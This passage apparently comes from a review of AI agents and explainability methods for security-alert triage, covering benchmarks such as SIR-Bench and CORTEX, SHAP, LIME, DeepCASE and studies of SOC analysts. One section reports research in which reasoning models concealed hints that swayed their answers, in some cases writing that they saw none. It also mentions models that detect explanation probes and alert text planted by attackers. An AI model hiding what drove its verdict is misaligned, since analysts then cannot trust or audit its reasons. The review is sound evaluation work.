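Other tests suggest that 1.2% may be optimistic. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases, which they created by replaying variations of real incidents in the company's cloud. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks but wrongly escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases, a false-positive rate of 26.6%. At a base rate of 0.01%, its precision would be about 0.04%.

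The harmless cases in SIR-Bench were harder because the researchers designed them to look like attacks, using activity such as legitimate administrative work. The researchers say experienced analysts typically detect 85–90% of attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. By that standard, the agent was about as good as these analysts at rejecting false alarms and better at detecting attacks. But the human figures come from everyday SOC work, not from the same 794 cases.

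Begimher and colleagues also checked for what they call alert parroting, in which an agent reaches a verdict by restating the alert. They counted findings that the agent could have made only by searching, such as which files an intruder had opened with a stolen account. The agent averaged 5.67 such findings per case. They report that this covered 41.9% of what experts expected, but their figures for the four attack types average only about 34%. Coverage was lowest for malicious programs, at 18%, because the agent's main log recorded actions in the cloud account and not what ran on individual machines.

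### CORTEX

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a multi-agent system on several thousand investigations from working security operations centres. One agent manages the process, and another assigns each alert to one or more of seven workflows, such as unusual file access or impossible travel. Specialised agents then gather evidence for each workflow, and a final agent writes the report. The system escalates the alert if any workflow indicates that it should.

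CORTEX's workflows use written criteria. The impossible-travel criterion requires action when two sign-ins are more than 500 miles apart and the journey time isn't feasible. Applied literally, it would escalate the alert for the employee whose VPN exits in Warsaw, so this part of CORTEX is close to an ordinary detection rule, though it produces a better report.

CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. The researchers also say that it cut the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%, but they define this rate as errors among the alerts that the system judged not to need action. Read literally, that would mean about one in seven of the alerts CORTEX dismissed did need action. The paper lists recall among its measures but doesn't report it, so readers can't tell whether the rate measures false alarms or wrongly dismissed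 alerts.

CORTEX needed 23,600 tokens and two and a half minutes per alert to achieve this improvement, while the single agent needed only 4,152 tokens and 45 seconds. An F1 of 0.78 on real investigations may well be a greater achievement than AIDA's 0.958 on a staged attack, but the two figures can't be compared directly.

### Shorter reasoning

Another way to save time is to make the model write less. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to justify each verdict in three to five bullet points. To make the training examples, they had a language model write 10 to 15 steps explaining how an alert should be classified. They then measured how much each step affected the probability a model gave the correct label, and kept the steps with the most effect per token.

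AIDR runs in two stages. A model in the cloud names the general type of threat in about four tokens, and a specialised model on the organisation's own computers then writes the bullet points and the verdict. On a dataset of 100,000 alerts from several kinds of security tool, AIDR assigned the right risk level 94.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% for a model that wrote out its reasoning in full. It took 2.31 seconds per alert instead of 3.89. It used 29% fewer tokens in the main comparison, although the AIDR paper reports a 68% reduction elsewhere.

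AIDR is fast partly because it classifies each alert as it arrives, without investigating. It therefore can't use facts missing from the alert, such as an employee's use of a VPN. Its accuracy fell to 72.1% on UNSW-NB15, a dataset it wasn't trained on, and recovered to 85.2% after further training that included 500 examples from that dataset. Its false-positive rate on the original data was 9.8%, which would be very high for a stream of mostly harmless alerts.

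Zhao and colleagues say that the short lists make decisions easier to audit and give analysts more confidence, although no analysts took part in the tests. Five bullet points are quicker to read than fifteen, but they may leave out what an auditor needs, because the selection kept steps that changed one model's prediction, and a different model makes the final decisions.

### Newer models and longer investigations

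GPT-4.1 was already old when Tsegai and colleagues published their study, and newer models investigate better. Wang and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on reconstructions of ten real hacking campaigns. The agent receives three leads, only one of which comes from the attack. The task goes beyond triage because the agent also has to establish what the attacker did, citing log records for each step.

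With all logs available, running only the searches suggested by the leads retrieved enough evidence for 16.4% of the attacker's provable actions, while GPT-6 Astra retrieved enough for 80.3%. The 11 models averaged 44.3% across seven versions of the logs with different gaps.

The written reports were much weaker than the searches behind them because agents often retrieved evidence and then failed to cite it. On average, the reports' citations supported only 25.0% of the provable actions. The available logs also affected which actions the reports supported. When the researchers removed the network logs, average citation coverage of the actions that the remaining logs could still prove fell only from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, and they supported a similar number of new ones instead. A SOC that tracked only the average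 would not notice that its agent was now documenting different parts of the same attack.

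## Explaining why an alert was raised

An agent's report can cite log records for an analyst to look up, but a learned detector often produces only a score. Some explanation methods work out which measurements most affected the score, while others have a language model write reasons for it. An explanation can be wrong about how the model reached its output. Even a correct one can mislead an analyst who takes it as evidence of an attack.

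### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides a model's score among its input measurements by adapting a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a detector scores sign-ins by two measurements: whether the device is new (A) and whether the country is unusual (B). Both are true of one sign-in, and the score depends on which of them the detector has:

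| Known measurements | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| A only | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.90 |

A's contribution depends on which measurement comes first. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.02 to 0.30, a gain of 0.28. If B comes first, A then raises the score from 0.10 to 0.90, a gain of 0.80. SHAP assigns A the average, 0.54. B gets the average of 0.08 and 0.60, which is 0.34. The starting score of 0.02 and the two contributions add up to 0.90.

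For n measurements, the contribution of measurement i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of measurements that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected score given only the measurements in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With 40 measurements, there are about 550 billion such sets for each measurement, so software samples them or uses shortcuts that suit the type of model.

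Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software substitutes values from a background set of events. The choice of background affects the result. For example, an unusual country would contribute less if the background events came from travelling sales staff, because the substituted values would often be unusual countries too.

SHAP contributions can also hide interactions between measurements. A new device alone raises the score only to 0.30, but its SHAP contribution is 0.54. Of the final score of 0.90, 0.52 comes from the combination of a new device and an unusual country, and SHAP splits this equally between them. An analyst who sees only the two contributions, 0.54 and 0.34, can't tell how much of the score comes from the combination.

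A more basic limit is that these numbers explain only the model's output. An employee who takes a new laptop on holiday gets the same 0.54 and 0.34 as a thief with a stolen password. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends including SHAP values in forensic reports only as supporting material, because they aren't causal and can't prove malicious intent on their own.

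### Approximating the model around one alert

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a 2016 method by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, starts by making many altered copies of the alert. It runs the detector on each copy, gives more weight to copies that are close to the original, and fits a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of the measurements. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

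L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the detector, L is the error g makes in reproducing f's scores, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

LIME can use the four scores in the table as the scores of its altered copies, if "not known" means that an ordinary value replaces the measurement. If all four count equally, LIME gives A 0.54 and B 0.34, the same as SHAP. If each altered measurement divides a copy's weight by four, A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.50. Both results are correct for their weighting, but an analyst's screen is unlikely to show which weighting the software used.

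LIME estimates how the score would change if this alert were slightly different. The estimate may not hold for other alerts, and it can be poor even for this one if the detector's behaviour is too complicated for a weighted sum to approximate.

### Explanations made of rules

A single decision tree is as readable as a hand-written rule, but a random forest combines many trees and is harder to read. *Learning to Explain Cyberattacks*, by Pereira, Moradbeikie and colleagues, condenses a forest of 20 trees into a decision predicate graph. Each node is a test such as "at most 1.5 acknowledgement packets", and each link joins tests that follow one another in the trees. The graph ranks tests by how much of the forest's later decision-making runs through them.

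The acknowledgement test, which came first, matched 74% of the flooding attacks in a public dataset of smart-device traffic and only 1–2% of harmless traffic. An analyst can understand the test and check the count in the logs. It would still make a poor alarm by itself, because if one flow in 1,000 were a flood, only about 4–7% of its matches would be real attacks.

Readable tests also help engineers find flaws in the training data. Pereira and colleagues warn that if the dataset's makers recorded attacks over longer periods than harmless traffic, a test on packet counts might be detecting the length of the recording instead of the attack. Four of the 18 highest-ranked tests use "time to live", the counter that revealed attacks in UNSW-NB15. This dataset may not have the same flaw, but an engineer who sees the list knows to check for it.

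The graph describes the whole forest, so it doesn't identify the tests that led to a particular alert. An explanation also doesn't correct errors by itself. *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that SHAP and LIME reduce false positives only if someone uses their explanations to change a threshold or a triage rule.

### Measuring the quality of an explanation

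Researchers usually test faithfulness by replacing some measurements with neutral values and running the model again. If the explanation is faithful, replacing the measurements with the largest contributions should change the score most. A common measure is the correlation between the contributions and the score changes, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Stability tests check whether similar alerts get similar explanations, or whether the same alert gets the same explanation twice. Complexity measures how widely an explanation spreads the contributions across measurements, which matters because people can check a few reasons more easily than many.

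Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, ran such tests on real alerts from the SOC at Tallinn University of Technology. They trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, and it classified 3,985 of 4,000 test alerts correctly. They explained 2,000 of its decisions with SHAP, LIME and two methods designed for neural networks, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients moves from a reference input to the actual alert in small steps and adds up each measurement's effect on the score. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity for the alert with its activity for the reference input.

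| Measure | DeepLIFT | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Largest change between similar alerts (lower is better) | 0.0008 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Complexity (lower is simpler) | 2.26 | 3.03 | 2.47 | 2.17 |
| Share of analysts' five chosen measurements in the top five | 68% | 53% | 47% | 34% |

DeepLIFT did best on every criterion except complexity, where Integrated Gradients was slightly ahead. The complexity scores are entropies, so assuming natural logarithms, a score of 2.26 is equivalent to dividing the credit equally among about ten measurements, and 3.03 to dividing it among about 21. Even the simpler explanations are therefore long for a busy analyst.

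The last row measures how highly each method ranked the five measurements that SOC analysts had named as most important. This differs from faithfulness, because a model can reach correct verdicts for reasons no analyst would choose, and a faithful explanation should then disagree with the analysts. Two of the five measurements also explain little. One is the detection rule's serial number, and the other is a label from a separate algorithm that marks unusual alerts, so an analyst would still need to find out why that algorithm marked this one.

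### Explanations based on impossible traffic

SHAP and LIME both run the detector on altered inputs, some of which could never occur. An altered record might describe a connection that uses UDP, a protocol without acknowledgements, but contains TCP acknowledgement packets. Its average packet size might be larger than its maximum. The detector still scores these records, and the scores influence the explanation.

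El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, prove that if two detectors behave identically on all possible traffic, a method that tests them only on possible traffic must explain them identically. A method that also tests them on impossible traffic may explain them differently, although no SOC could ever observe a difference between them. Earlier work that the paper cites found that models can detect the artificial inputs of SHAP and LIME and respond to them differently, so the maker of a flawed model could produce innocent-looking explanations.

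The researchers built a version of LIME that repairs altered records so that they obey network protocol rules, and compared it with ordinary LIME for three types of detector on four datasets. In six of the 12 comparisons, ordinary LIME chose the same top measurements on every run, while the new version's average overlap between runs was only 0.575. For lists of five, that would mean two runs typically shared three or four measurements.

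Perfect repeatability was therefore a weak sign of quality. The faithfulness correlation also changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, so the choice of altered inputs could reverse the test's conclusion. These results don't show that the repaired version is better, and for neural networks its average faithfulness was −0.07, compared with 0.28 for ordinary LIME. The repaired version also draws its samples differently, and the study can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the repair. The faithfulness test replaces measurements with averages, which may again create impossible traffic.

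The results also conflict with those from Tallinn. Among the ordinary methods for neural networks, SHAP was the most faithful, at 0.63, and DeepLIFT came third, at 0.51. The two studies used different models, data and replacement values, so neither ranking necessarily applies to a SOC's own detector. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to the same neural network on one dataset, the two methods' rankings of the measurements were slightly negatively correlated, at −0.14. An analyst could have received quite different reasons for the same score, depending on which method the vendor installed.

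Speed may influence that choice. The protocol-aware DeepLIFT took about 7 milliseconds per explanation. The repaired LIME took about 1.7 seconds, which is fine for one alert on an analyst's screen but slow for explaining every alert in a large stream.

### Which earlier alerts mattered

Contact with an unknown server is more suspicious if the same machine made a suspicious download five minutes earlier. DeepCASE therefore explains each alert using the earlier alerts on the same machine. A neural network learns to predict the alert from these earlier ones, and gives each of them an attention weight that reflects how much it contributed to the prediction. DeepCASE then groups alerts whose weighted histories are similar, and an analyst labels a sample from each group. A new alert gets the label of the nearest group. DeepCASE leaves the alert to an analyst if the network's confidence is low,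 the alert type is new, or no group is close enough.

The analyst sees which earlier alerts had the most weight and can compare the case with others that a person has judged. But the network learned its weights by predicting which alert comes next, so a high weight means that an earlier alert helped with this prediction, not necessarily that it is a sign of an attack. For example, two harmless alerts that a nightly backup always triggers together would predict each other well.

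Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, tested how DeepCASE performs when attacks are very rare. They used 24.5 million alerts that a SOC collected at an educational institution over about five weeks. The period contained no real incidents, so they replayed ten successful attacks, which produced 616 alerts. They then made three smaller datasets by switching off noisy rules more and more aggressively. They averaged the results over five runs.

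| Rules | Harmless alerts in test | Attack alerts recognised | Attack alerts left to analysts | Attack alerts labelled harmless | Harmless alerts sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 19.4 million | 2 | 610 | 3 | 104,316 |
| Lightly tuned | 3.4 million | 3 | 606 | 7 | 192,843 |
| Moderately tuned | 217,672 | 334 | 281 | 0 | 23,912 |
| Heavily tuned | 78,098 | 441 | 174 | 0 | 11,703 |

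With untuned rules, DeepCASE recognised almost no attacks. It left nearly all of them to analysts, mixed in with more than 100,000 harmless alerts, so only 0.6% of the alerts analysts received were related to an attack. Heavy tuning raised that share to 5%. Light tuning didn't help, although it removed over 80% of the harmless alerts.

The improvement seems to come from the changed balance between harmless and attack alerts rather than from removing particularly confusing rules. When the researchers removed harmless alerts at random until the balance matched the heavily tuned data, DeepCASE recognised 447 attack alerts, about as many as before. They couldn't fully separate the effects of the rarity of attacks and the uneven frequency of alert types, because the two changed together.

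These figures don't show how well DeepCASE would work in a SOC, because the researchers copied some attack alerts from the test data into the training data. Otherwise, DeepCASE would have had none to learn from. Heavy tuning removed no attack alerts here, but ten attacks are too few to show that heavy tuning is safe. Switching off old rules at the commercial SOC described earlier would have hidden real incidents.

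To judge the explanations, an expert from the SOC rated how relevant each earlier alert was to each attack alert. Teuwen and colleagues compared these ratings with DeepCASE's weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and 0 when no alert has weight in both. If the expert rates two earlier alerts as equally relevant and DeepCASE gives all the weight to one of them, the similarity is 0.71.

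About a quarter of DeepCASE's explanations matched the expert's ratings exactly, and about half scored 0.75 or higher. With untuned rules, about 30% scored 0.25 or lower, so they mostly pointed to the wrong alerts. The explanations usually matched the expert's ratings more closely after tuning.

A second expert who rated 11% of the cases agreed with the first only about as well as DeepCASE did. The experts had the most difficulty when no earlier alert was relevant, because they still had to decide where the weight should go. The researchers therefore draw no strong conclusion about how correct the explanations are. The comparison also measures agreement with a person, so it doesn't show whether the weights determined DeepCASE's own label.

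### Reasons written by a language model

A list of weights is hard to read, so some systems use a language model to explain a detector's verdict in words. *eX-NIDS* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 a set of 50 malicious network traffic records and told them that a detector had flagged each one. Two experts counted an explanation as correct only if every argument in it was valid. GPT-4 explained 40% of the records correctly and Llama 3 explained 26%. Typical errors included calling an ordinary temporary port number suspicious.

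The researchers then added definitions of the measurements, protocol names, and the location, reputation and history of each network address. This raised GPT-4's figure to 80%, but Llama 3's only to 36%. *PAIEL*, by Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, takes a similar approach to industrial network traffic by looking up each message in the protocol's specification, and reports better explanations than a language model gives unaided.

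A language model can describe traffic correctly without explaining why the detector flagged it. The model in *eX-NIDS* has no access to the detector's workings, only to its verdict that the traffic is malicious. In the paper's main example, the first reason the model gives is that the source address was known for password guessing. But the system looked up that reputation after the detector flagged the traffic, so it can't have influenced the verdict. All 50 records in the test were real attacks, so the test doesn't show what the model would write about a false alarm.

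The same example has a subtler problem. GPT-4 calls a connection of over 71 minutes a possible sign of unauthorised access, because the record lists a duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds. But the record also lists 47 milliseconds in each direction, and a 32-bit microsecond counter overflows after about 4,294,967 milliseconds, 47 more than the listed duration. The connection almost certainly lasted 47 milliseconds. The explanation is fluent and quotes the record accurately, but it relies on a value produced by a software error.

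Even when a language model makes the verdict itself, its written reasons may omit something that influenced it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but doesn't appear in the written reasoning, the reasoning is incomplete. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, disclosed such hints in only 1–20% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint, although one had influenced their answers.

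A 2026 comparison of 12 open-weight models, also cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, found that faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size. Training that rewards only correct answers can reduce faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy stays the same. This is a concern for any SOC that trains a model only to match analysts' verdicts.

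None of these experiments used security alerts, but alerts contain many possible hints. A "high" severity label, or text that an attacker has put in a web request, could sway a verdict without appearing in the stated reasons. A SOC can test for this by changing the label and running the alert again. It should repeat the test several times, because a language model's answers can vary even when the input stays the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models partly for this reason.

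### Cited evidence and free narrative

A good explanation of a real attack is weak evidence that the next explanation is right. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on computer logs from 51 attack and harmless scenarios. When the models correctly found an attack, their explanations averaged between 3.79 and 4.64 out of 5, depending on the task. Another language model gave these scores, and in a sample of 30, its scores were within one point of the human raters' scores 93% of the time.

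But the models also flagged a lot of harmless activity, with equally specific reasons. The researchers examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, the explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as "the most damning evidence", although the dataset's makers had labelled the activity harmless. The task existed and the model had quoted its name correctly, but the name didn't show what the task was for. (Four of the 19 cases were ambiguous enough that another security team might have wanted an alert.)

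Quoting evidence at least lets somebody test whether it influenced the verdict. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) took this approach with messages between industrial machines. They reduced each message to six short fields, including the type of command, its length and the time since the previous message. GPT-4o labelled the message normal or critical. In a separate step, the model was given its label and had to copy out the fields that supported it.

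The researchers then reran the classification on altered messages. When they kept only the cited fields, the label stayed the same in 95.6% of cases, so the cited evidence was usually enough to produce the label. When they removed the cited fields, the label changed in 95.3% of critical cases but only 44.2% of normal ones, so the model would have labeled most normal messages the same way without the evidence it cited.

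This difference matters for systems that close alerts, because they mostly explain harmless verdicts. A likely cause of the difference is that a message looks normal when it contains no warning signs, and a model can't quote signs that aren't there. A useful explanation of a closed alert may therefore need to list the warning signs the system looked for and didn't find.

GPT-4o was much worse at identifying what would have changed its verdict. When Kong and colleagues asked it for a single change that would reverse the label, its suggestion worked only 23.4% of the time. The high figures for cited evidence come from an easy setting. Each message has only six fields, so citing two or three covers much of it, whereas an agent in a SOC may have to choose among thousands of log records. Messages with fields missing are also unlike real traffic, a weakness that SHAP and LIME share.

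*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for money-laundering alerts, which would also suit a SOC. The model may cite only records that the system has retrieved, and a separate checker compares the citations, numbers and dates with those records. The system then changes a fact that supposedly led to the verdict, and tests whether the verdict and the written reasons change as expected. For the Warsaw sign-in, a SOC could remove the record showing that the address belongs to the company's VPN. If the system still closes the alert, the VPN wasn't the deciding reason, even if the explanation cites it.

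In *MARS* (2026), a system for analysing malware, the language model only makes claims about a file, each with a category and a severity, and fixed rules turn these claims into the final score. Anyone who has the stored claims can recalculate the score and see how much each claim added. The claims can still be wrong, and a second run may produce different ones, so an analyst has to check them against the file.

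## Whether explanations help analysts judge alerts

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be of little use to the analyst reading it. An analyst who opens an alert wants to know what happened and how to check it, but a SHAP or LIME chart shows only how much each measurement contributed to the score.

### What analysts get and what they ask for

Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed ten people who worked in or with one SOC two alerts about network reconnaissance. The first came from a hand-written rule that fires when one address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The second came from a neural network, with a table of the three measurements that SHAP or LIME ranked highest. This was the SHAP version:

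| Measurement | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | IPv6 with no next header | 0.18 |
| Time to live, source to destination | 254 | 0.14 |
| Window size announced by the source | 0 | 0.09 |

The participants found the rule's alert easy to understand. One person liked that the table pointed to measurements "I never would have thought of checking", but the group generally felt that it didn't explain enough to support a decision. They didn't expect either kind of alert to be quicker to analyse. Many also wanted to know more about the model itself. This surprised the researchers, who had planned to hide such details.

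New clues of this kind can be misleading. The network was trained on UNSW-NB15, so the table's second row may be the time-to-live giveaway again, which comes from the laboratory setup used to create the dataset rather than from the attacks. If so, an analyst who looked for that value in real traffic would be misled, even though the explanation accurately described how the network made its decision.

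Eriksson and Grov asked participants what makes a good alert. Participants wanted the alert to name the attack it was meant to detect and to make clear which addresses were internal. They also wanted to know where the sensor was in the network, how often the rule or model had been right before, and what colleagues had concluded about similar alerts. These answers had little to do with contributions to a score. SHAP can't supply most of the information they wanted because the model never had it as input.

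*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) found similar preferences in a survey of 248 SOC professionals and interviews with 24. The paper illustrates the difference with a failed login by a user called "admin". SHAP would give high values to "invalid user", "admin" and the source address, all of which the analyst can already see in the log line. A more useful explanation would give facts the analyst can look up: the same address had tried to log in to several machines, this machine has no "admin" account, and the address belongs to a known password-guessing campaign.

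The interviewees mostly wanted a short summary, the suspicious addresses or files, and a next step. One said they ignored long explanations during triage. Tier 1 analysts wanted brevity, Tier 2 analysts wanted to see how several alerts were related, and Tier 3 analysts were the most interested in how the model worked.

Rastogi and colleagues rated interview statements for trust and complexity and averaged the ratings to produce a curve. On this curve, trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls when there is too much. The curve is plausible, but it summarises opinions, so designers can't use it to determine how many lines of explanation are too many.

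### Why analysts accept less accurate systems

Rastogi and colleagues also report that participants would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. One analyst reasoned that extra information that was 60% accurate would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that the team would learn from experience which cases those were.

An AI whose evidence analysts can check can save them more time than a more accurate one that gives them nothing to check. Suppose investigating an alert by hand takes 15 minutes and checking the AI's evidence takes three. If the AI is right 60% of the time and the analyst investigates by hand whenever it is wrong, the average is 3 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 minutes per alert. With a system that is right 80% of the time but offers nothing to check, an analyst who refuses to close alerts on trust still spends 15 minutes on each one.

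The calculation assumes that the three-minute check catches every error, but an explanation can be relevant and still be wrong. The language models that raised an alarm over the harmless "clear_logs" task also gave relevant-sounding reasons. An analyst who stops checking once an explanation seems relevant will accept many of the 40% that are wrong.

Experience may not correct this either. Analysts discover false alarms far more often than missed attacks, so they would learn that the tool overstates threats but not that it misses attacks. Rastogi and colleagues warn that junior analysts could put blind faith in an authoritative-looking explanation they don't fully understand. Their finding about accuracy is based on what participants said they would accept. It would take an experiment to find out whether the same people would notice a wrong output that came with a good explanation.

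### Right verdicts with weak reasons

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) examines analysts' own explanations. Twelve analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own organisation, using their usual tools but no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

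The researchers accepted a reason if it showed that the analyst understood the cause, or if another analyst could have used it. Copying the alert's title or writing that something was suspicious didn't count.

| Case | Alarm | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False | 12 | 8 |
| Outbound traffic from developers' machines | False | 11 | 1 |
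| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated packets from a Wi-Fi device | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script, quarantined | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts reached the correct verdict in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. The paper counts 22 sound reasons for those verdicts, although its case-by-case results add up to 23. It expresses the 22 as three different percentages, which is why summaries of the study disagree. They are 39% of the reasons given for a correct verdict (the figure in the abstract), 37% of all correct verdicts and 31% of all decisions.

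Even the 83% is less impressive given that calling every alarm false would have scored 67%. The paper also lists the Windows case as a false alarm but labels it a true one in a footnote, because the machine should never have produced this traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score falls to 75%.

The gap between recognising harmless traffic and explaining the alert was widest in the case of the developers' machines. Eleven analysts recognised the traffic as harmless, but only one explained that a firewall rule written for developers had triggered the alert. Some participants confirmed that they had gone by what felt normal. This approach fails if an intruder takes over a developer's machine and the traffic still feels normal.

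Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of what they asked for was in the logs or the SOC's database of machines. The three best performers compared several log fields with that database. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good reasons, and an analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons. One analyst finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence without looking closely at the addresses or domains.

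The test may have been harsh. Most participants said they had too little time, and some may have known the cause but described it badly because they weren't used to writing out their reasons. Grading was also partly subjective, and the three reviewers initially agreed on 82% of their ratings. The test covered only one SOC and six hand-picked cases, so the 39% could be quite different elsewhere. But even if analysts know the cause, failing to explain it in writing is a problem for a SOC, because the next shift has only what they wrote.

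### Human explanation as a standard for machines

These results suggest that analysts often can't explain their decisions, which is also a common objection to AI in security. Analysts' reasons are therefore a poor benchmark for a model's explanations. Researchers who compare the two may be comparing the model's explanation with a guess, as the disagreement between two experts about DeepCASE's explanations already suggested. One participant's entire justification was "action was prevented, it is OK", and an AI trained to write reasons like those in this study would sometimes produce similar ones.

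Analysts can reach a correct verdict through skill they can't explain. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier fieldwork in which analysts decided by intuition and often couldn't put their knowledge into words. Such intuition is hard to pass on to a colleague, and harder to correct when the organisation changes.

AI alerts still need explanations, even if analysts sometimes act on hunches. An analyst's hunch affects one alert at a time, and a colleague can question it, whereas a model may apply the same bad reasoning to thousands of alerts before anybody reads one.

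A fairer standard for both is verifiability, meaning that someone else can confirm the deciding fact without repeating the investigation. "This address is our vulnerability scanner" meets the standard because a colleague can look up the address in seconds. Eight of the 12 analysts gave an explanation like this for the scheduled scan, where one fact was enough to judge the alert. They did much worse when the evidence was spread over several logs, but software is good at collecting scattered evidence.

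### A fixed procedure for gathering evidence

Analysts can also improve without any AI. Kersten and colleagues worked with three senior analysts at a commercial SOC to write down what a junior analyst should look up before deciding. The procedure has 13 steps in four stages:

1. Relevance: how specific and how old the detection rule is, and whether the SOC is responsible for this part of the network.
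2. Other alerts: how often this alert has fired before and why, and what else fired around the same time.
3. Context: the related logs and traffic, what kind of machine the target is, and whether its behaviour changed.
4. Evidence of an attack: what the attack would do, who is behind the address, whether it succeeded and how much it matters to this customer.

The procedure has no thresholds and leaves the verdict to the analyst. In the test, ten interns judged 200 alerts, 22 of which came from attacks that the researchers had replayed into the SOC's systems. Five interns followed the procedure and five worked as usual. Each intern judged 80 alerts, and each alert went to two interns in each group. A senior analyst had labelled 50 of the alerts, including all 22 from attacks, so each group has 100 verdicts that can be scored against those labels.

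| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts overall | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Attack alerts escalated | 39 of 44 | 29 of 44 |
| Harmless alerts dismissed | 53 of 56 | 53 of 56 |

The procedure raised the probability of a correct verdict from 82% to 92%. According to the paper's abstract, it made analysts 2.5 times more likely to be right, but that figure is a ratio of odds (92 to 8 against 82 to 18), not of probabilities. The gain on attack alerts matters more, since the share of these that the interns missed fell from 34% to 11%.

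The interns' notes suggest how the procedure worked. Those without it often dismissed an alert after a single check. One rejected an alert about a known backdoor because the connection had fewer than 50 packets, but the SOC used that cut-off for password guessing and it was irrelevant to this alert. Interns also expected another type of alert to be false because it so often had been. One who followed the procedure had the same expectation ("It's weird. JA3 is never interesting for us"), but then found a related alert and escalated both.

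The procedure probably also leads to more false alarms, which the table doesn't show. Among the 150 unlabelled alerts, none of which came from the replayed attacks, the interns who used it escalated 25 times and the others 15 times, and most of the extra escalations were presumably false alarms. The groups were also successive intakes rather than randomly assigned, and the first group had additional training. Two of the five interns in the comparison group made nine of its 15 misses, so individual ability may explain part of the difference between the groups.

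Kersten, Beelen and colleagues later listened to five junior analysts at the same SOC think aloud during 400 investigations (*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*). The analysts nearly always looked at the context, but considered the detection rule, related alerts and evidence of an attack only about half the time. In 24 investigations, they dismissed a harmless alert directly because a web server had returned a "404", meaning the requested page didn't exist.

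The researchers then put the four stages into a panel in the SIEM, with some facts filled in and searches ready to run. Four other analysts used it for 36 investigations. On attack alerts, they always checked for related alerts, which analysts had done half the time before the panel was added, and they needed a median of 5.5 actions instead of eight. They saved no effort on harmless alerts, and sometimes kept searching after they had enough evidence to close one. The study measured how the analysts investigated, so it doesn't show whether the panel improved their verdicts.

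Software can also suggest which evidence to look at. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 people without SOC experience, who saw a selection of relevant measurements and SHAP-based evidence for and against each type of attack, but no recommended answer. Accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. The gain can't be attributed to the SHAP evidence alone, because participants received it together with the selected measurements.

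### An AI companion in a university SOC

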